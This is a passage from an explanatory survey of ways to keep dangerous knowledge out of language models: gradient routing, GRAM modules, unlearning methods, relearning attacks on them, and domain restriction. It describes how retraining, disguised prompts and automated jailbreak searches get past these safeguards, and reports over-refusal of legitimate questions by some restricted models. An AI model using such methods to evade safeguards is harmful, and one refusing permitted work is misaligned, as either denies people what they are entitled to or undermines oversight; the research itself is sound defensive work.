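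For each training example, the training procedure calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. It uses these numbers, called the gradient, to adjust the weights. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 lets an adjustment through, and a value of 0 blocks it. If virology texts have a mask of 1 in one part of the network and 0 everywhere else, only that part learns from them.

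In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved a small group of weights for that knowledge. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles could change all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

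At the same level of general knowledge, this model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data, even when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Reaching the same general performance took about 5% more computing power. In the relearning test, the model needed 350 steps to recover its knowledge of biology, as many as a model trained on the most strictly filtered data, while a model treated with RMU needed 50.

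The method is most useful for unlabelled unwanted text. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on simple stories in English and Spanish, left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled, and tried to remove the model's Spanish. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the equivalent of less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

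Once labelled Spanish text has made the reserved weights good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly adjusts those weights too, an effect researchers call absorption. Leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but even the largest is tiny by current standards. The method left the model slightly worse at English than filtering the training data did.

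### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, published in July 2026, is called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds small modules to each layer of a language model, one for every sensitive subject. The output of such a layer is

h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in).

Here h_in is the list of numbers that enters the layer and h_out is the list that leaves it. E_1 is a large core module for general knowledge, and E_2, E_3 and so on are the small ones. m_i is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. If module 2 covers virology and is the only small module on, the output is E_1(h_in) + E_2(h_in).

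During training, the kind of text in each batch determines which parts are on and which parts learn. In the main experiment the rules were as follows, with the last row taken from a separate test of missing labels:

| Text in the batch | Parts that are on | Parts that training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, plus one random module 20% of the time | All parts that are on |
| Sensitive subject | Core and that subject's module | The module every time, the core half the time |
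| Unlabelled | Core and all modules | Core and all modules |

"Core" in the last two columns includes the rest of the shared network. Occasionally turning on a random module teaches the core to work with or without the modules. Letting sensitive text adjust the core half the time makes the whole model somewhat better, but leaves more of the sensitive knowledge in the core, where nobody can remove it.

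To measure what a model has kept or lost, Roland and colleagues compare it with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. The compute ratio is the number of training steps the baseline needed to reach the model's loss on a subject, divided by the number it needed to reach its own final loss. If the baseline trains for 20,000 steps, and a GRAM model with virology turned off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 12,200 steps, the GRAM model's compute ratio for virology is 12,200 / 20,000 = 0.61. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the baseline, so developers want a ratio near 1 for subjects they keep and a low one for subjects they remove.

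Like the 7,000-fold slowdown, the ratio makes differences in loss look larger than they are. If loss is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, a ratio of 0.61 means the loss is only 5% higher.

In the main experiment, models with 800 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and code. They also trained on 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. With the virology module on, the compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. With a module off, GRAM did about as badly on that module's subject as a model trained on filtered data, and its general performance stayed close to the baseline. In sample sentences, the extra errors were mainly on technical terms such as "fission", while ordinary words were as easy to predict as before.

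Brief retraining on a removed subject restored about as much knowledge in GRAM as in a filtered model. It reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method called MaxEnt. The retraining used only about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect a more determined attacker to recover part of the knowledge from any of these models, including filtered ones.

When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM removed subjects more effectively than filtering. Its average compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a filter that had to treat unlabelled text as harmless. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99 for the filter.

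Roland and colleagues then trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. As the models grew, filtered models fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on the rest, and GRAM followed the same pattern. This may be because small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can pick up from any text, while large ones learn more about specific subjects. The evidence is weaker for the largest models because the researchers trained each model only once at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and a change in their procedure distorted GRAM's virology score at 5 billion.

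A developer who relies on filtering has to train five models to offer one with none of the four subjects and four with one subject each. GRAM produces all five in one training run, with a fifth of the compute. Four switches allow 16 combinations, so a developer who wanted every combination would need a sixteenth of the compute that filtering requires.

A simpler method performed similarly to GRAM in the main experiment. The developer trains one model on filtered data, then trains a small add-on for each subject, using the same total compute as GRAM. However, the add-ons worked less well when several were on at once, and they did not protect against missing labels. GRAM is therefore worth its extra complexity mainly for developers who need combinations of subjects or cannot label their data well.

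### Different abilities for different users

With GRAM, a developer could give a vetted biosecurity laboratory a model with its advanced virology module turned on and give everyone else the same model with that module off. This extends the principle of least privilege from what a system may do to what it knows. It would also ease the main difficulty with removing dual-use knowledge from a model, which is that the people who need it lose it too.

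Cruder methods can give a similar result. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a model trained on filtered data and offering trusted users a version retrained on the missing material. A filtered model can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt, and EleutherAI points out that this weakness could be useful. A company could keep dual-use documents in a database and let the model read them only when it works for trusted users.

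All these arrangements require the developer to decide whom to trust, and GRAM also requires the developer to protect the switches that turn its modules on. Unlike a model trained on filtered data, the complete GRAM model still contains the dangerous knowledge, so a thief who copied all the weights would have it. The modules also would not restrain a misaligned system that could turn them on.

A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights. AE Studio, which developed GRAM with Anthropic, says in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named the method as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

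### Frontier models and real dangers

The largest model of known size in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters and was not competitive even with other open models of its size. Most trends with model size are favourable, but Rathi and Radford warn that they could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses. Nobody knows how well GRAM's separation would last after developers fine-tune the model to follow instructions.

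Nearly all the experiments removed a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, such as medicine, Spanish or published virology papers. Chen and colleagues did filter material on actual weapons, but they measured the result with multiple-choice questions. Someone trying to make a weapon would need help with planning and failed experiments, and a model might provide that help without knowing the facts in the test. When the same knowledge is used for both vaccines and weapons, it may also be impossible to remove one use and keep the other.

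A capable model might also piece the missing knowledge together, which was Bostrom's worry about the machine that knew only peptide chemistry. A filter that removes every description of a dangerous procedure still leaves the textbooks the procedure depends on, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some texts may improve an ability without mentioning it. Small models that answer exam questions are unlikely to reconstruct much this way, but an agent that can work through a research problem for hours might. None of these studies has run a proper test, which would give a strong filtered model ordinary textbooks and plenty of time, then check how much of the forget set it could work out.

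## Removing knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model, usually at a small fraction of the cost of training a replacement on filtered data. Current methods can stop a model from using chosen knowledge in ordinary conversation, but they are much worse at removing it from the weights.

### Two goals in one objective

An unlearning method has to make the model worse on the forget set while keeping it as good as before on the retain set. Researchers usually combine the two goals in one number, which training then tries to make as small as possible:

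L = L_forget + α L_retain.

L_forget falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and L_retain rises as it gets worse on the retain set. The developer chooses α, and a higher value better protects the model's other abilities but removes the unwanted knowledge less aggressively.

The simplest L_forget is the ordinary training loss with a minus sign in front. If a model gives the correct next word a probability p, its ordinary loss on that word is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 50%, 4.6 when it is 1% and 9.2 when it is 0.01%. Training normally reduces this loss, but the minus sign makes training increase it on the forget set, a method called gradient ascent.

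The loss in gradient ascent has no upper limit. A model that gives the correct word a probability of 1% is already nearly useless on the subject, but gradient ascent keeps lowering that probability, because going from 1% to 0.01% doubles the loss. The weights it changes also handle grammar and general vocabulary, so the damage spreads. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested LLMU, an earlier method built on gradient ascent, on a model with seven billion parameters. The model's score fell by 6 points on dangerous biology and 13 points on general knowledge, and its conversation score fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

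Adding a well-chosen retain term to gradient ascent limits the damage, and researchers call this combination gradient difference. But gradient ascent still does not truly reverse training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to the middle of 2026, concludes that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path and leaves most of the model's internal representation of the subject intact.

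Another remedy is to give L_forget a target that the model can reach. MaxEnt, which Roland and colleagues compared with GRAM, trains the model to give every possible next word the same probability on forget text. Once the model does so, L_forget stops changing it.

### How RMU works

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, also has a fixed target, but sets it inside the network. The lists of numbers that pass from one layer of a language model to the next are called activations. RMU scrambles them when the text is about the unwanted subject and preserves them when it is not. It works as follows:

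1. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model for comparison.
2. The developer picks a random direction u in the space of possible activations and a scale c. Their product, c·u, is the target, and it stays the same throughout.
3. The model processes some forget text. The training program measures the squared distance between the activations at one chosen layer and the target.
4. Both copies process some retain text. The program measures the squared distance between the new model's activations and the original's.
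5. The program adds the two errors, adjusts the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce the total, and repeats the process with more text.

If h is an activation in the model under treatment and h₀ is the original's activation for the same token, the total is

L = ‖h_forget − c·u‖² + α‖h_retain − h₀‖²,

averaged over many tokens.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token from a virology paper has the activation (5, −1), so its error is (5 − 6)² + (−1 − 8)² = 82. The activation of a token from a football article has moved slightly, from (2, 5) to (2, 5.5), so its error is 0.25. With α at 100, the total is 82 + 100 × 0.25 = 107. Training lowers this total by moving the virology token's activation a long way toward (6, 8) and the football token's activation back toward (2, 5).

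The later layers receive nearly the same meaningless signal for every virology text, so they have little usable information. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* shows mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in each token it produces, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but general Wikipedia articles worked better. Training on texts close to the forget set tended to restore the knowledge the method was removing.

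### WMDP and the first results

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test to measure unlearning. It has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and O'Brien and colleagues took their biology questions from it. Publishing questions about how to make weapons would have been dangerous, so the experts who wrote the test asked about knowledge that leads up to such information, is closely related to it or is one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

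The experts also removed 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues used these as a private test and found models scored about the same on them as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public test is a reasonable stand-in for the more sensitive material, at least for knowledge that fits in a multiple-choice question. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails the test probably lacks knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but a model that passes may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

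An earlier form of RMU, called CUT, calculated its target by comparing the model's activations when told that it was a novice with those when told that it was an expert. In early tests on Zephyr-7B, the model that LLMU had damaged, CUT reduced the biology and hacking scores almost to chance and lowered the general knowledge score by only 1.5 points. Li and colleagues reported that RMU, which uses a simpler random target, also preserved most of the model's general abilities.

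RMU has sometimes had worse side effects in later work. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, once to remove knowledge of biology and once to remove knowledge of hacking. The paper used a reduced set of WMDP questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Model | Treatment | Biology | Hacking | General knowledge |
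|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 64.0% | 57.6% | 65.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU for biology | 26.7% | not given | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU for hacking | not given | 28.7% | 52.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Xiao and colleagues were proposing an improvement on RMU, and other settings might have removed less of the knowledge the model was meant to retain. Other researchers have kept that loss under 5%. Even so, the table shows how much the loss depends on the model and on how aggressively the developer applies unlearning.

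Li and colleagues also tested whether the treated model still held the knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from its activations, but these did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that get past safeguards extracted an answer from an untreated model in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the treated one after 2,500 steps. Li and colleagues took these results as evidence that the method did more than mask the knowledge.

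### Hiding knowledge and erasing it

Removing knowledge from a model's weights is different from blocking the model's access to it, much as burning a library book is different from taking its card out of the catalogue. A visitor who relies on the catalogue won't find the book in either case, but one who searches the shelves can still find the book that wasn't burned. Tests of a model's answers, and even of its activations, cannot always show whether knowledge has been removed, because it may still be in the weights without reaching the activations.

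Shankar and colleagues distinguish three depths of unlearning. A model may stop expressing the knowledge, its internal representation of the subject may weaken, or it may become equivalent to a model that never saw the forget set. They found no method in the families they reviewed that reaches the third. The depth a developer needs depends on the purpose. A chatbot that recites a copyrighted novel only needs to stop reciting it, but dangerous knowledge has to be gone from a model that strangers can retrain.

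A stricter definition comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Take the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and imagine a world in which the correct answer was 1949. A model trained in that world would have slightly different weights. If unlearning really erases the fact, nobody should be able to tell from the finished weights which world the model came from. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the answer, Y, is zero:

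I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

The definition applies only to facts that a model could not work out or guess. For example, a model that knows any history can work out that the organisation is less than a million years old, so no method can erase that knowledge from it.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can retain knowledge that its behaviour doesn't reveal. The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. The English-only model represented the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions until the two behaved almost identically on both languages.

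When Lee and colleagues retrained both models on Korean, the imitator learned it far faster than the model that had never known it. A similar pair of models, trained to do arithmetic with and without multiplication and division, gave the same result. Most unlearning methods try to make a model produce the outputs of one that lacks the unwanted knowledge. The imitator was trained on exactly those outputs, and its weights still contained the knowledge.

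### The relearning test

How quickly a model relearns a subject is an imperfect test of whether the knowledge was removed. If someone retrains a model on virology and it then answers virology questions, the retraining may have uncovered old knowledge or taught new knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues found that some tests add a substantial amount of new information to the model, which casts doubt on those tests' results.

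Deeb and Roger avoided this by using facts that cannot be inferred from one another. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 does not help anyone work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. They made a model unlearn a set of such facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth. Retraining could not have taught the model those remaining answers, so if it could now give them, they must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

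They mostly used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and tried three methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from four collections:

- the years of major events in the twentieth century
- general exam questions, grouped so that the retraining subjects had little to do with the tested ones
- WMDP questions, from which they removed near-duplicates so strictly that only 785 of 3,260 remained
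- invented birthdays of invented people, which they first had to teach to the model.

Each fifth contained 157 facts. Deeb and Roger set each method's strength so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set.

The recovery rate is the accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. For all three methods, it was at least 88% on the events, the exam questions and WMDP, which means most of the knowledge had remained in the weights.

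The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. If the original model scores 60%, a model that knows nothing will score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of about 53%, or roughly four fifths of the original's margin over chance.

Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the facts about events. The model had lost much of its general usefulness without losing the knowledge it was supposed to forget. This rules out the explanation that unlearning fails only because it must be weak enough to preserve the model's other abilities.

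The result for the birthdays was different, though Deeb and Roger had to correct their paper to show this. In an early version, retraining seemed to recover the birthdays as well. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and some of the invented people turned out to be listed more than once with different birthdays. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so these two methods had erased most of that knowledge. The recovery rate for RMU stayed high, so it had not erased most of the birthdays.

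The corrected result means that facts can be erased from a trained model in at least one case. It also casts doubt on any unlearning test that uses facts added to a finished model by fine-tuning, because such facts may be much easier to remove than those learned in pretraining. Most of the dangerous knowledge that worries developers comes from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they had just one collection of facts added this way.

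Two checks support the test. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones after retraining on the rest, so retraining taught it little about them. Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew the facts were only hidden. They stored the birthdays in the first half of the layers and let unlearning change only the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

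Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model could pass with all its knowledge intact. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some facts might not uncover the others.

### Copying the model into fresh weights

If knowledge remains in a model's weights after unlearning, one answer is to replace the weights. Distillation, a common way to make a smaller or cheaper model, trains a new network (the student) to reproduce the predictions of an existing one (the teacher). Lee and colleagues made a teacher unlearn something, then distilled that teacher into a student that started from random weights.

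The student learns only from the teacher's predictions, so if those no longer reveal any Korean, the student does not learn Korean, even though the teacher's weights still contain it. The developer can also train the student on unfiltered text, because the student learns to match the teacher's predictions and not the text itself. The developer therefore has to label only a small sample for the unlearning step, less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in these experiments, whereas filtering requires classifying every document.

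Distilled students took much longer to relearn the removed knowledge than models that had only been through unlearning, and some took about as long as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. How well a student resisted relearning depended on its teacher. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was supposed to keep, and 6.8% on multiplication and division, which it was supposed to lose. The MaxEnt teacher had 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted relearning better than the RMU student did.

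Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the teacher's weights without discarding them. Their method, UNDO, starts the student from

θ_start = (1 − m) θ_unlearned + m s N,

where θ_unlearned stands for the teacher's weights, N is random noise, s sets the strength of the noise and m sets how much of the old network to give up. At m = 0 the student is identical to the teacher. When m and s are both 1, it starts from purely random weights. The more of the old network the researchers gave up, the longer the student needed to recover its useful abilities and the better it resisted relearning.

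At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing power that retraining required. That comparison assumes that the original model already exists. A developer who has not yet trained one would use less computing power by filtering the data from the start than by training a model and then applying UNDO. UNDO makes more sense for a company that was going to distil its model anyway, since adding an unlearning step beforehand takes little extra computing power.

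These results come from models with around 100 million parameters and from knowledge that is easy to separate, such as Korean. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, and scaled down the old weights by only a quarter. UNDO again slowed relearning, but the model's general-knowledge score was 4.88% lower, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the student needed more training, since its training text was only 0.015% of Gemma's original data. They may well be right, but nobody has yet shown that a full-length training run would work for a frontier model.

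### Methods aimed at relearning

Xiao and colleagues studied why retraining on a few facts brings back many others. A model's activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, which many texts share. Existing unlearning methods mainly change activations along those shared directions, so retraining on a handful of facts restores them for every text at once, often by more than 90%. Changes along the many minor directions, which are more specific to each text, are harder to reverse.

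Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the shared directions from the activations before calculating L_forget, so that training has to work on the minor ones. They combined it with two existing techniques. MLP Breaking disrupts the parts of each layer that seem to store facts, and CIR removes the shared directions from the weight adjustments. Each cell below gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Deeb and Roger's test after unlearning, then after retraining.

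| Method | Hacking | Biology | Years of events | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 45.5–56.8% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 22.1%, then 29.7% | 32.7%, then 39.4% | 64.6–65.0% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.9%, then 31.6% | 22.8%, then 26.4% | 25.9%, then 30.9% | 63.8–64.7% |

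This is a large improvement on the 2024 results. With all three techniques, accuracy after retraining stayed within seven points of chance, and the model lost hardly any general knowledge. Most of the gain came from CIR. Adding MCU to plain RMU only reduced the hacking score after retraining from 54.6% to 53.9%. The full combination also had a smaller rebound than MLP Breaking and CIR alone on two other models of similar size.

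Caution is warranted because safeguards against retraining have tended to hold only until someone retrained the model in a different way. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared ten earlier defences, including RMU, several methods designed to resist retraining, and O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions.

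Every defence failed at some learning rate. TAR, one of the defences designed for the purpose, held the model to about 31% for 510 steps at the lowest rate but failed after about 66 steps at higher ones. RMU lasted about 23 steps at the highest rate, while an untreated Llama model lasted 10. The filtered model lasted longest, at about 126 steps. Deeb and Roger similarly overcame another of these defences by searching more widely for training settings. A developer who tests a safeguard at only one learning rate could easily believe, wrongly, that it works.

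The 60% threshold measures something different from Deeb and Roger's test. The untreated Llama model started at 48.2%, so a model had to do better than one with nothing removed to reach the threshold. Retraining must therefore have taught it some of the answers or how to handle the questions. Rosati and colleagues show that someone with suitable material can make a model good at the subject despite these defences, but not how much of the original knowledge survived. The comparison also left out distillation, CIR and MCU, which have not yet been tested with the same search.

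Rosati and colleagues' own method, SpecDef, rescales some of the model's weights so that its answers stay the same but ordinary retraining breaks it. At a strong enough setting, SpecDef withstood every learning rate they tried. But they also proved that a sufficiently expert attacker can undo any defence in a broad class that works by slowing retraining, including SpecDef. The work required grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Such a defence may prevent accidental or casual misuse of a published model, but it does not remove any knowledge, and determined attackers could get past it.

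For now, there is better evidence for keeping knowledge out through data filtering, or separating it from the rest through GRAM, than for removing it later. Unlearning can still be useful for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because hidden knowledge is much harder for customers to reach when they cannot access the weights. Li and colleagues had this case in mind. They did not try to protect against retraining after release, because a company can apply unlearning again just before it deploys a model.

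### Limits that better methods would not remove

Present methods fail to erase knowledge, but erasing it seems possible. Networks without the knowledge exist, such as models trained on filtered data, and distillation seems able to turn a small model into something close to one. Even a perfect method would leave other problems. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez et al., 2025) points to dual-use knowledge, abilities that a model can rebuild from harmless parts, side effects on other safeguards, and the difficulty of verification.

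Dual-use knowledge is a problem partly because removal methods are imprecise. The method that Li and colleagues tested on Zephyr-7B left the model's college-level biology and computer science nearly intact, but it also removed much of its introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. A more precise method might keep the introductory material, but if a fact has both good and bad uses, someone would still have to decide whether the model should know it. Li and colleagues wrote questions to measure dangerous chemical knowledge but decided not to try to remove it, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model. For biology and security, they suggest reserving the full model for vetted users, and Rathi and Radford later suggested the same for filtering.

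A capable model might also reconstruct erased knowledge, just as it might reconstruct filtered knowledge. WMDP uses the components of a cyberweapon as a proxy for the weapon, on the assumption that a model without the components cannot build the whole. But many components have everyday uses, and Li and colleagues included only those that are mainly offensive. Erasure cannot stop a model from working out an answer that is no longer stored in it. Deeb and Roger's definition excludes from erasure any fact that a model can infer from the rest of its knowledge.

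Unlearning can also interfere with other safeguards, because a model may need some knowledge of a subject to recognise and refuse requests about it. Rathi and Radford's filtered model could still refuse such requests, but a model treated with RMU tends to produce gibberish when a clear refusal would be more useful. According to *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), a single word from the forget set in an otherwise harmless question can make models treated with RMU and similar methods misbehave. A doctor who mentions a virus in passing could get a useless answer to a question about something else. Xiao and colleagues add that people could use more durable unlearning to remove a model's safety training or hide where the model came from.

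Even if a method removed knowledge perfectly, the developer would struggle to verify this, because they would have to show that something is absent. Deeb and Roger's test works for isolated facts, but they point out that a similar test would be hard to build for an ability such as programming, where practice on one task helps with others. The abilities that matter most for weapons and hacking are largely like this. To check that a skill is gone, a developer can at best compare the treated model with one that never had the skill, and for a frontier model that means paying for the second training run that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

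## Restricting a model to one domain

In 2023, a researcher who later worked on *Deep Ignorance* distinguished two kinds of scoping. Blocklist scoping removes named abilities, such as hacking or advanced virology. Unlearning is one way to do this. Allowlist scoping keeps only the abilities the model needs for its intended use.

If a company that wants a tax assistant takes a general model and removes its knowledge of hacking and virology, the assistant can still play chess, write poems and give medical advice. An assistant built from an allowlist of subjects would know tax law, arithmetic, enough ordinary language to understand customers, and very little else.

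The main reason to prefer an allowlist is that it can remove failures nobody foresaw. A blocklist covers only the dangers someone thought of, but a general model may also have abilities its developers never tested, or react badly to an unusual input that never came up before release. Restricting an assistant to tax work removes many of these failures along with its abilities unrelated to tax.

An allowlist does nothing about failures inside the domain. The assistant could still get a deduction wrong or help a customer hide income.

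Companies often fine-tune a general model on examples of a particular job, but this doesn't produce a narrow model. Large language models are very resistant to forgetting, so a model trained on thousands of tax questions gets better at tax and can still play chess.

### Tests for a narrow model

The same researcher proposed a set of tests for a well-scoped model. Chess makes a harmless example of an ability that the tax assistant should lack:

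- When a customer asks for the best move in an ordinary conversation, the assistant can't find it.
- It also fails when the question comes in an unusual form, for instance in a language that was rare in its training data.
- Deliberate attempts to get around the restriction don't work.
- Brief retraining on a few chess games doesn't bring its play back.
- A chess book in the prompt doesn't turn it into a good player, although it may quote from the book.
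- Researchers can't read good moves from its internal activity.
- It plays worse than the original general model does when told to pretend that it can't play.
- It is still good at tax, and at the arithmetic and explanation that tax advice involves.

These requirements are hard to meet. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted retraining fairly well, but they did much better on the filtered subject when the prompt contained the missing information.

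An allowlist is also harder to check than a blocklist. A developer who removed virology can test the model on virology, but one who tried to remove everything except tax has no complete list of subjects to test. They can only sample some and hope the rest are similar.

Companies and researchers restrict models to one domain in ways that offer very different levels of assurance. They can have the system decline off-topic requests, put a mathematical bound on the probability of off-topic answers, or make a model that lacks abilities outside that domain.

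### Declining off-topic requests

The simplest restriction is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's request. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, used system prompts to turn each of a range of models into 21 different assistants, including one for a bank and one for medical appointments. The prompts listed permitted and forbidden topics and gave examples of good refusals. Each assistant then received 50 on-topic questions and 3,351 off-topic ones, as well as versions of the off-topic questions disguised to look relevant. These are some of the results in English:

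| Model | On-topic questions answered | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Mistral turned away disguised questions fairly well, but it also turned away more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. The two best models did well on all three measures, and newer models may do better. But Lei and colleagues consider a high score necessary but not sufficient, because they still got off-topic answers from leading models by disguising a request further.

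Adding a reminder of the instructions after each request helped some models a lot. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 refused 85% of the disguised questions, up from 4%, and still answered 98% of the on-topic ones. But the same reminder cut the share of on-topic questions that Gemma-3 (27B) answered from 74% to 37%, so operators would have to test the reminder on the model they use.

Training a model to decline off-topic requests is usually more reliable than telling it to. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several methods at IBM. In one experiment, a model with a system prompt refused 42% of off-topic requests from categories kept out of training. A training method called Circuit Breakers raised this to 79%. Like RMU, it preserves the model's activations on permitted tasks and disrupts them on others.

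When the researchers had varied examples of off-topic requests, ordinary fine-tuning worked best. They typically used about 2,000 permitted requests with correct answers and 2,000 off-topic requests with short refusals. When the examples were less varied, Circuit Breakers did better, and using one method after the other often combined their advantages. The need for variety brings back some of the difficulty with blocklists, because the developer has to collect examples of what the model should refuse and hope that it also refuses off-topic requests not covered by the examples.

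*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) avoids that problem with a gate that needs only on-topic examples and rejects or reroutes anything that looks too different from them. According to the paper, wrong refusals may affect some topics and groups of users more than others. A tax assistant with such a gate might turn away customers who have unusual jobs or describe their finances in unfamiliar words.

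None of these methods guarantees anything beyond the results of the tests. The model still has the abilities it declines to use.

### A bound on off-topic answers

Domain certification sets an upper limit on the probability that a system will give a particular off-topic answer, whatever the prompt. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called VALID, which uses a general model, L, to write the answers and a much smaller guide model, G, trained only on text from the permitted domain. A guide for tax assigns a reasonable probability to tax advice and an extremely low one to a soup recipe.

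1. L writes an answer y to the user's prompt x.
2. The system calculates L(y|x), the probability that L gave this answer, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives the same text without seeing the prompt.
3. If the answer has N tokens, the system accepts it when

log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN,

where k is a number that the operator chooses. A lower k makes the system stricter.

4. If the answer fails, L writes another. After T failures, the system declines to answer.

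Call the whole system M. Its probability of giving the answer y then has the upper bound

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The system can return y only if y passes the rule, which means that L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). L writes y with probability L(y|x) in each attempt, and there are at most T attempts, so the probability that the system returns y is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound doesn't depend on x, so it holds for every prompt, including one designed to defeat the system.

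For example, with 10-token answers, a single attempt and k = 2, the rule accepts an answer if L's probability for each token is, on average, at most four times the guide's.

| | Tax answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| L's probability per token | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Guide's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio | 2 | 10 |
| Decision | Accept | Reject |
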